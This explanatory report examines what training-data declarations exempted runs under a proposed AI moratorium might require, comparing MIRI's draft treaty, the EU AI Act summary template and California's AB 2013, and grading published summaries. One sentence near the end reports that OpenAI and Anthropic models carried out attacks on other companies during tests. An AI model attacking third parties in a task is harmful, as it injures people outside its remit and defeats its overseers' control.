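# Training data summaries for AI training runs exempted from a moratorium

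## Why an exempted training run would have to declare its data

A moratorium on AI training is an agreed ban on training runs above a set scale. Its supporters fear that developers will otherwise build systems that nobody can control, but several of their proposals would allow some runs under supervision. A hospital group might want a model that helps doctors read scans, and an AI safety laboratory has to train models in order to study them. The moratorium's authority can exempt a run through a standing exception for its purpose or by approving it individually. In a data declaration, the developer of an exempted run tells the authority where its training data came from, what subjects the data covers, what share of it another AI model wrote, and what dangerous material the developer removed.

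As of 3 December 2026, no moratorium on AI training is in force and no authority exists to administer one, although more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) reports that the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but a dialogue does not limit training. President Trump has since said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

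Companies have slowed down only voluntarily. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed the start of its next model's main training stage by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a moratorium. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for legislation instead. Draft agreements are therefore the only evidence of what an exempted run's developer would have to disclose.

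### How developers train a model

These drafts mainly concern large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds long sequences of them through the model. At each point in a sequence, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates the small change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction, and applies those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

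Pre-training is this procedure on a very large scale, often over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The model learns whatever chemistry or grammar it knows from this text, not from rules written by engineers. This is the basic reason an official who wants to know what a model is for, or what it might do, would ask about the data.

Post-training covers the later stages, in which the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour. One method is to continue the pre-training procedure on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software changes the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a simple program that checks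 whether code runs. The developer supplies the tasks and the scoring, but the model generates most of the text it trains on. A list of documents therefore describes reinforcement learning poorly, though it describes pre-training well.

The usual measure of a run's scale is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training, a rule of thumb gives the figure:

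training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction at one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections takes about four more operations. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

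The rule counts a token every time the model processes it, including repeat passes over the same text. If a design activates only part of the model for each token, only the active parameters count. For reinforcement learning the rule is a rough guide at best, because generating the attempts also takes computation. Even so, it ties the data to the scale of the run. A developer who has declared the parameters and the tokens has in effect declared the FLOP too, so a reviewer, the official who reads the declaration and decides on the run, can quickly check whether the three figures are consistent.

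### What the draft agreements ask for

The fullest draft of a moratorium is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It aims to prevent the development of AI that far exceeds human ability until somebody knows how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a new international authority, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system from day to day. Either country could veto the Body's decisions.

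Under Article IV, a developer needs no permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts, and inspectors must approve it. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The 10-billion-parameter model from the example above falls between the two thresholds and would need approval. The upper limit is deliberately low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

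A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which for Scher and colleagues includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Suppose that a company trains such a model, openly released, on hospital records. The company has to stay under 10²³ FLOP, and the hospital records are the new data. But most of the model's abilities come from older data that the company may never have seen, and Article IV does not specify whether the report has to cover that older data.

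The article's fourth paragraph lets the authority grant carveouts for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carveout can create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. It can also permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would then differ from an illegal run mainly in its purpose. The draft's definitions don't cover medical technology or any of the other purposes, so somebody would have to decide, run by run, whether a model really is medical.

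How much that person would learn about the data depends on the version of the draft. The web version, *Article IV* on the site of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has the same thresholds as the November 2025 paper but a different procedure.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the report | Training code and a FLOP estimate | Training code, all training data and a FLOP estimate |
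| Access to the data | Supervised access to all of it, with logging | The same, on site or through a secure channel that the authority approves |
| Approval | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, but the authority may extend the period | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the facility |
| Taking data away | No specific rule, only protection against copying and disclosure | Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices |
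| Sharing details of the run | Only if the run violates the treaty | With the United States and China |
| Granting a carveout | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | Decision of the authority, subject to a veto |

The web version lets the authority's staff inspect the data. The paper makes the data part of the report itself, but the same article keeps them inside the training facility, so in effect reviewers must go there to see them. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement likewise puts code, data and estimated FLOP in the report and has staff examine the data in person at the secure site. Under both versions, refusing sufficient access is a ground for denying the run.

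Neither version prescribes a form for the data. By contrast, Article V of the paper requires each state to file a register of its chip clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and to update it at least every 90 days. For training data there is only the phrase "all training data", with no list of sources, count of tokens or breakdown by subject. The authority could ask for these details without any change to the text, because Article IV allows it to request any additional documentation about a run.

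Inspectors would also want a data summary to help them check a developer's methods. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and Scher and colleagues include data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, the most advanced models of their time. If the approved list follows that definition, inspectors would need to check how the developer selected its data or generated them with another model.

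Two older proposals have no comparable requirement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower threshold at 10²¹. Developers between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The proposal mentions training data only in its definitions. An auditor might well ask for the data, but no clause requires developers to declare them.

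The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, and suggests 1 billion parameters. General systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be allowed only if their safety could be guaranteed. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would be left alone. PauseAI doesn't call for a duty to declare data either, but two of its demands would be hard to carry out without one. The agency would want to know what a system was trained on to tell whether it is narrow or general. PauseAI also proposes a ban on training with copyrighted material, which nobody could enforce without some account of the sources.

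### Why a summary, if inspectors can see the data

Scher and colleagues ask for the data itself, not only a declaration. Inspectors would then have the whole collection, so it is unclear what a summary could add, particularly one written by the developer, who has an interest in the outcome.

One reason to require a declaration is that nobody can read all of the data. A trillion tokens of English come to roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 5,700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Inspectors would use software to search the data and draw samples, but they have to know what to search for, and a sample is much more informative when there is a stated figure to test it against. If the developer has declared that 4% of the tokens are virology papers, an inspector can draw a few thousand documents and check whether that is about right. Without that figure, the same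 sample gives a rough picture of the data but no way to catch the developer in a false statement.

The declaration can also arrive before any inspectors travel. Both versions of the draft require the report before the run begins. Early information is especially valuable under the web version, which treats a run as approved if the authority neither acts nor asks for more time within 30 days. A few pages showing which applications are routine and which are unusual would let the authority send its inspectors where they are needed.

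A standard form makes runs comparable, which raw data do not. This matters because medium-sized runs are supervised so that the governing body knows whether AI capabilities are rising and why, as Scher (2025) explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty. If two models were trained a year apart with 6 × 10²² FLOP each and the later one was far better, the developer may have found a better algorithm, through a kind of research the draft restricts, or may simply have used better data. Without descriptions of both data sets in the same categories, the authority would struggle to tell whether the improvement pointed to a possible violation.

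Declarations are also needed because some training data must stay secret. Scher and colleagues say their access rules should protect personal identifying information, health information, classified data, trade secrets and banking data. A medical exemption would attract the runs whose data is hardest to share. Yet the authority is to share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing, so that each can make its own checks. It can hardly share the patient records, but it could share a statement that a run used 40 billion tokens of hospital notes from a certain group of hospitals between certain years. Arms control has long used such declarations. Scher and colleagues cite several, including the inventories of warships and their tonnage that states exchanged under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

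The risk is that a summary would replace inspectors' access. Developers would much prefer sending a form to admitting foreign inspectors, and a government that wanted an agreement quickly might accept the form and drop the access. The arguments above support a declaration only in addition to access. Without access, it would be an unverified claim by an interested party. The public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models is the closest existing requirement, and it is roughly in that position.

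### The three questions a reviewer would ask

*Does the data fit the permitted purpose?* Since a carveout can lift the ceiling on training altogether, a developer with a general model has an incentive to present it as a medical one. A reviewer can catch a crude attempt from the compute and model size alone. Suppose an applicant under the medical carveout wants to spend 10²⁵ FLOP on a language model with 100 billion parameters. The rule of thumb gives about 17 trillion tokens. Published medical research comes to far less than that, so most of the data must be something else, and the reviewer should ask what. There may be a legitimate reason for it, since a model needs a great deal of ordinary text to learn to discuss a diagnosis in clear sentences. Scher and colleagues would permit work on specific applications unless it would "advance general cognitive capabilities". The reviewer therefore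 has to judge whether the general text supports the medical application or is the main point of the run, which requires knowing the proportions of each kind of data.

*Does the data contain hazardous material?* This means text that would help someone cause mass harm, especially by biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber means. The question goes somewhat beyond the draft by Scher and colleagues, who aim chiefly to prevent loss of control over superintelligent systems and count misuse, including novel biological weapons, as a further danger that a halt would reduce. They set no rule for what the data may contain, although an inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. The question is still pressing because some exempted runs may have good reason to use hazardous material. A model for vaccine design has good reason to train on virology, and a team that tests whether models can assist an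 attacker may need a model with some dangerous knowledge. A yes or no would therefore be of little use to a reviewer, who needs to know which hazardous subjects remain in the data, how much of each and why, and how the developer removed the rest.

The authority most wants to know how capable the model will be, but this is the hardest thing to find out. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they write that nobody can confidently predict these before training. They use FLOP as a stand-in because an authority can measure it. Miotti is more hopeful, or at least less explicit about the difficulty, and lists predictions of dangerous capabilities among the things a developer might have to provide.

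Training compute also becomes a weaker stand-in for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued for three years, a run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would reach a capability that had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Their proposal bans much research on algorithms to prevent this. But they attribute the gains at a given scale to better data as well as better algorithms, and Article IV doesn't limit data quality. Two runs with the same FLOP estimate could therefore produce quite different models, and the data declaration is the only document in the file that might show the difference in advance.

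The authority would not have to rely on that forecast alone. Under Article IV it can demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and it can order a pause if the model's capabilities or behaviour look worrying.

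## The EU template for public summaries, and how it has been filled in

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of each model's training content. The Act calls these companies providers. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Unlike the draft moratoriums, the AI Act is in force, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine providers that ignore the requirement.

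The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) consists of a six-page form and seven pages of explanation. Officials drafted it after a 2024 consultation that drew over 430 responses, and 111 companies, rightsholders' groups and other interested parties commented on later versions.

The EU would not require a summary for every run that a moratorium might exempt. Commission guidelines from July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP as a rough lower limit for general-purpose models, and a model with a narrow function doesn't count as one even above that figure. A hospital's scan-reading model would therefore usually need no summary, and neither would a model that a safety laboratory trained for its own research and never released. Providers also don't have to publish the summary until the model goes on the market, after training is over, but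 the reviewer of an exempted run would need the information before training starts.

### The form, field by field

The provider first identifies itself, the model and the release date. A company that has modified somebody else's model declares only the data it used for the modification, names the original model and links to that model's summary if there is one. The same rule could fill a gap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A company that retrains an open model would declare the new data and point to the original developer's declaration for the rest. The arrangement works only if the original developer has published something useful. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, and they may omit information that is lost or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they explain the omissions.

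Providers then report the size of the training data, separately for text, images, audio and video, measured after cleaning and before training. For text they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a range of 10,000 to one, which is far too wide for a moratorium because a provider would tick it for runs that use very different amounts of compute. For a model with 10 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass over 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. One pass over 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to their ceiling of 10²⁴.

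Besides the size, providers describe the types of content. The European Commission suggests categories such as fiction, scientific text, press publications, social media comments and source code, but does not require providers to state each category's share. Providers also give the date of the most recent data and describe the languages covered.

The second part of the form deals with sources, in six groups.

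*Public datasets* are ready-made collections that anyone can download free of charge, such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data the provider used in the same medium. A provider that used 4 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every dataset above 120 billion tokens and could describe the rest in general terms. It would not have to name a 100-billion-token collection of biology papers, which is about 10 million papers at 10,000 tokens each. Splitting a dataset doesn't avoid the rule, because the Commission counts the pieces together.

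*Licensed data* requires the least disclosure. The provider states whether it has bought licences from rightsholders and ticks the types of media they cover. It must name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms.

*Scraped data* is what the provider's own crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, have collected. The provider gives the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the months of collection and the kinds of site visited. It must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized firms need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If filled in completely, this list would be the most useful item on the form for a reviewer, who could sort the domains by subject and see whether a supposedly medical model had trained mainly on programming sites. But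 the list would not show how much content came from each domain, and a small site full of dangerous laboratory protocols would rarely make the top 10%.

Under *User data*, the provider answers yes or no to whether it trained on people's conversations with the model and whether it trained on data from their use of its other services, then describes those services. The Commission excludes data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. This exclusion would be awkward for a moratorium, because a medical exemption may depend on such data from a hospital, and the hospital notes would be missing from the field where a reader might first look for them.

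In the template, *synthetic data* means the outputs of another AI model used directly for training. The provider must name the models that generated the data if they are on the market and describe them if they are not. It doesn't have to state how much of the training data they produced.

*Other sources* is a free-text box for everything else, such as scanned books and examples written by paid experts.

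The last part of the form covers data processing. EU copyright law allows companies to copy publicly accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has objected, so the provider explains how it respected such objections. It also describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the data, for instance with keyword lists or classifiers (programs that sort documents into categories).

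### What the Commission left out, and why

The form has no field for the mix of subjects, the quantity of data from each source or hazardous content. The European Commission left out the first two deliberately, and does not require providers to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The only field on removal covers material that is illegal under EU law, above all child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and works used without permission, and most hazardous content is legal. For example, a published paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is lawful to own and to train on, so a developer that had removed every such paper would not need to mention it.

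The same field also excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer that deliberately added more virology data, or prioritized the most instructive mathematics, would not have to disclose that either. Yet a reviewer would most want to know about these choices, since they can make a model more capable without adding any FLOP.

The omissions follow from the summary's main aim, which is to help people exercise their rights under EU law. A novelist wants to know whether the model trained on a site that hosts her books, and a private person wants to know whether the company used his chats. Neither needs to know what share of the tokens came from each source. The Commission also hopes the summary will help companies building on a model judge how diverse its data is, help researchers study the model's limitations and risks, and let competitors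 learn when one model was trained on another's output. Shares by subject would help the researchers, but the Commission did not require them.

The other reason is the protection of trade secrets. Recital 107, in the AI Act's preamble, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The Commission therefore varied the level of detail with the type of source. It asks for the most detail about public datasets, which are not secret, and the least about licences, because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. It expressly protects information about how providers curate their data. A rival could learn a good deal from a table of each source's share of the training tokens, since the mix of data is part of what makes one model better than another.

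That argument is much weaker under a moratorium. A data declaration would go to an authority and nobody would have to publish it, so the authority could ask for the whole mix. Some concern would remain, because the authority would pass details of runs to Washington and Beijing, and a company might reasonably fear that its recipe would reach a competitor in the other country.

Checks are also light, despite the size of the fines. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the data.

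### What developers document for regulators, and California's law

The AI Act also has a confidential channel. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation on their models and give it to the AI Office on request, through a Commission platform called EU SEND that protects confidentiality. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. For the model, this includes its intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters. For the data, it includes the type and origin, the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. The provider must also record the computation used in training, for example in FLOP.

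This is much closer to what a reviewer needs. The parameters, tokens and FLOP are in one file, so a reviewer could check them against each other. The file also covers data selection, which providers may omit from the public summary. But it still has no standard subject categories, and a developer could describe the "scope and main characteristics" of 10 trillion tokens in a sentence.

This file also has a standard form, the Model Documentation Form. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies that use the form give the size of the training data as a number instead of choosing a range. They describe its scope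 by field, such as healthcare, science or law, and explain any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. The form's main examples of such sources are illegal content and personal data, and they do not include weapons-related knowledge.

Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the confidential technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm, but they must still publish the summary. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Above the Act's threshold, providers also have to test the model for dangerous behaviour, including by deliberately attacking it. An exempted run in the draft's approval band would fall below that threshold.

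California has a third instrument, Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to people in the state, so it covers narrow systems as well as general ones. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. They list the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points in general ranges, the types of data, the period of collection, and whether the data contains personal information or works under copyright. They also state whether they bought or licensed any of the data, whether they cleaned or modified it and for what purpose, and whether they used synthetic data. Developers must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which the EU form does not require. This is among the first things a reviewer of an exempted run would need to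 know. The law does not address hazardous content, and it exempts certain systems, including those built for national security and available only to a federal agency.

None of these instruments was designed for a moratorium. The table shows how far each would help answer a reviewer's three questions.

| Instrument | Does the data fit the permitted purpose? | Does it contain hazardous content? | How capable will the model be? |
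|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Partly: types of content and main websites, no shares | Hardly: only measures against illegal content | Hardly: size band, names of generating models |
| Annex XI documentation (confidential) | Partly: intended tasks, scope of the data, how the developer selected it | Perhaps: filtering methods, no specific item on hazards | Some help: parameters, size of the data, FLOP |
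| Model Documentation Form (confidential, voluntary) | Better: scope of the data by field | Perhaps: measures to detect unsuitable sources | Some help: same figures in a standard form |
| California's AB 2013 | Partly: how the datasets further the purpose | No | Hardly: general ranges for size |

### Five early documents

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic test of how well providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models had filled in the template. It came out early in 2026. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

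They drew six dimensions from the literature on the quality of technical documentation. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, meaning whether a reader could act on the information. They then broke the form down into 242 checks, such as one for whether the provider's name is there and another for its contact details. The section on scraped data has 46 checks, and the section on user data has 14.

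One assessor scored each check as 1 for sufficient, 0.5 for partly sufficient or 0 for insufficient, and multiplied the score by a weight for importance. A second assessor reviewed the scores. Averaging the scores by dimension and section gave two percentages and two letter grades, from A to F. The calculation left out fields that didn't apply, so a company that used no synthetic data lost no points for leaving the follow-up fields empty.

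In January 2026 their search found only four documents that the publishers presented as summaries. They added a fifth, a "data summary card" that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
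| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

The Swiss AI Initiative did best, largely because it filled in every field, writing "not applicable" where necessary. SpeakLeash lost points because it referred readers to outside papers for its list of public datasets. Hugging Face left out the field for models on the market used to generate data and put that information under the next heading. Microsoft's document lacked whole sections, including the one on user data. Instead of stating whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

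These grades are useful for comparing documents but are not findings of compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteered more, so a provider could meet every legal requirement and still lose points. The assessors also designed the framework and did not score the documents independently of each other, so their complete agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable. They worked from the published documents, so a false statement would score well if it was clear and complete.

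Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in every section on data sources. It trained its model only on licensed data, which the form covers so briefly that a short "yes" was a complete answer. The score measures whether a company answered what the Commission asked, so a company can score high while disclosing very little about what is in its data.

Blankvoort and colleagues found the form hard to grade because much of it is narrative and providers presented the same information in quite different ways. They would have preferred more structure. This criticism applies more strongly to a moratorium, whose authority would depend on comparable declarations. Fields that accept only a number or a choice from a fixed list would leave providers much less room to answer with a general statement that they obey the law.

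### The large developers arrive late

The same January search began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them, five months after the duty took effect. A month earlier, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral offered only short passages about training data in their model documentation, far less detailed than the template requires.

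In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz presumed that the companies were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. They also rejected the argument that the task was too burdensome, since small teams had managed it. That is a fair point about effort, but the small teams had less to lose. Much of their work is open anyway, whereas a large company that describes its data in detail may help its competitors and the rightsholders who are suing it.

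The timing of the first large summaries supports the presumption. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026. Anthropic's form for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, the day the model came out. OpenAI's forms for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 July and 30 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, as it reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

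By 2 December the count had doubled to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker from the AI Accountability Lab that uses the same 242-check method. The lab had graded 64 of these summaries, and 46 scored C or C+ for transparency. The six that got an A or A+ all came from European developers far smaller than OpenAI or Google: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. For transparency, graded summaries from OpenAI and Google got C+, those from Anthropic and xAI got C or C+, those from Meta and Mistral got C, and DeepSeek's got D+. For usefulness, Google, Mistral and xAI got C, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek got D+. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published too.

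The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary, and some entries are debatable. One summary may cover several versions of a model if the content would be identical, and OpenAI did publish one for GPT-5.6 Luna. The lab acknowledges that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not need to publish a separate summary. A listed model may also have a summary that the lab hasn't found. Its staff came across several summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI links to its own from a general help page on the AI Act.

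### What two of the summaries contain

Two of the forms, both from developers of the most capable models, show how much a reader can learn when a company fills in nearly every field. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.

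Both companies ticked the top size boxes for text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and images (more than 1 billion). OpenAI also declared more than a million hours each of audio and video, while Anthropic marked both as not applicable. The top range for text has no upper limit, so a company with 11 trillion tokens and one with 100 trillion would tick the same box. This field is still of some use for the runs most in need of an exemption. A single pass over 10 trillion tokens takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP for any model with over about 17 billion active parameters, so a developer that ticks the top box for a model that large is in effect declaring that its run was above the draft agreement's ceiling.

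OpenAI lists general web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code, among other subjects. Anthropic lists software code, mathematical data, prose in many languages, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data it used in reinforcement learning. Neither gives proportions. Readers can see that both models were trained on code, which is already clear from using them, but not how much of the data was code.

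The summaries are also vague about data sources. Common Crawl is the only public dataset that either OpenAI or Anthropic names, and neither company identifies the edition, although Common Crawl regularly publishes new ones. Anthropic also lists "specialized datasets" from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face. The template requires a yes or no answer about licensed data. Instead of ticking either, OpenAI added its own box marked "Other" and explained that it has broad partnerships which may include access to private archives.

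Each company also named its crawler and gave its collection period. Anthropic's collection period runs from March 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI's starts in "approximately March 2013", more than two years before the company existed, so someone else must have collected at least some of that material, but the entry doesn't identify the source.

The Commission asks for a list of domains, but both companies described categories instead. OpenAI listed academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". Anthropic mentioned technical documentation, open-source software and mathematics sites, and said its data includes domains ending in .com, .org and .net. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had said which specific websites it had crawled.

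The companies could defend themselves by pointing to the Commission's notice, which describes the requirement as a summary of the list of top domains "in a summarised narrative form". A lawyer could read that as permission to write a paragraph. But the form itself calls for domain names such as "example.com", covering the top 10%, and suggests a downloadable file. The lab's reading is the stronger one, since a limit of 10% would make no sense for a paragraph of categories. The authority of a moratorium could avoid this dispute by accepting only a file of domain names and token counts.

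OpenAI disclosed more than Anthropic about its use of AI models to generate training data. It named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators of synthetic data and mentioned specialised internal and third-party models without naming them. Anthropic wrote only that its synthetic data came from speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, including some of its own unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed more about user data. It confirmed that it trains on conversations when users allow it or send feedback, and that it may also train on data from its employees' use of internal models.

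OpenAI's entry on illegal content names four methods that its measures "may include", among them hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Anthropic wrote one sentence, saying that it filters, scores, moderates and blocks. The AI Accountability Lab had objected to the word "may" in Microsoft's summaries, because readers can't tell whether the company did what it describes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber material anywhere on the form. OpenAI states several times that it filtered the data for "quality and safety", but doesn't say what it removed. The Commission didn't ask for this information, so neither company broke a rule by omitting it.

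The AI Accountability Lab evaluated the Opus 5 summary and gave Anthropic 100% for consistency and under 40% for completeness. The overall scores were 56.45% for transparency and 48.92% for usefulness.

In August the lab criticised Google for covering a whole family of models with one document, Mistral for not naming its crawlers, and xAI for saying nothing about child sexual abuse material in its entry on illegal content for Grok. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset that puts the summaries side by side, shows that they are most useful where a field has fixed answers, because readers can then compare models. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are in the top size band for text, and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 models are in the middle one.

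### The first enforcement requests

The Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies within a month of getting its new powers. This was its first regulatory move under the Act. Under Article 91, such a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for a missing summary.

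Reports differ on when the Commission sent the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, wrote on 26 August that the companies had already been sent them. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, after Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend. Mondaq's date is probably that of the announcement, since 29 August was the Saturday of that weekend. The requests must have gone out by 26 August.

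The reports also disagree about how many companies received which requests. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and a second set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A Commission spokesman gave more than 30 as the total for both sets. His account is more authoritative, so the number of companies contacted about missing summaries may be well below 30. The Commission did not publish the names. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, but in connection with attacks that their models had carried out on other companies during tests, not training data.

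On 11 October Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not establish that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), an executive at the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

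Outsiders have few ways to act on an inadequate summary. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, so an author who finds a summary too vague can't use it. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously. The Commission also advises providers to answer rightsholders who ask whether their sites were scraped, but providers don't have to.

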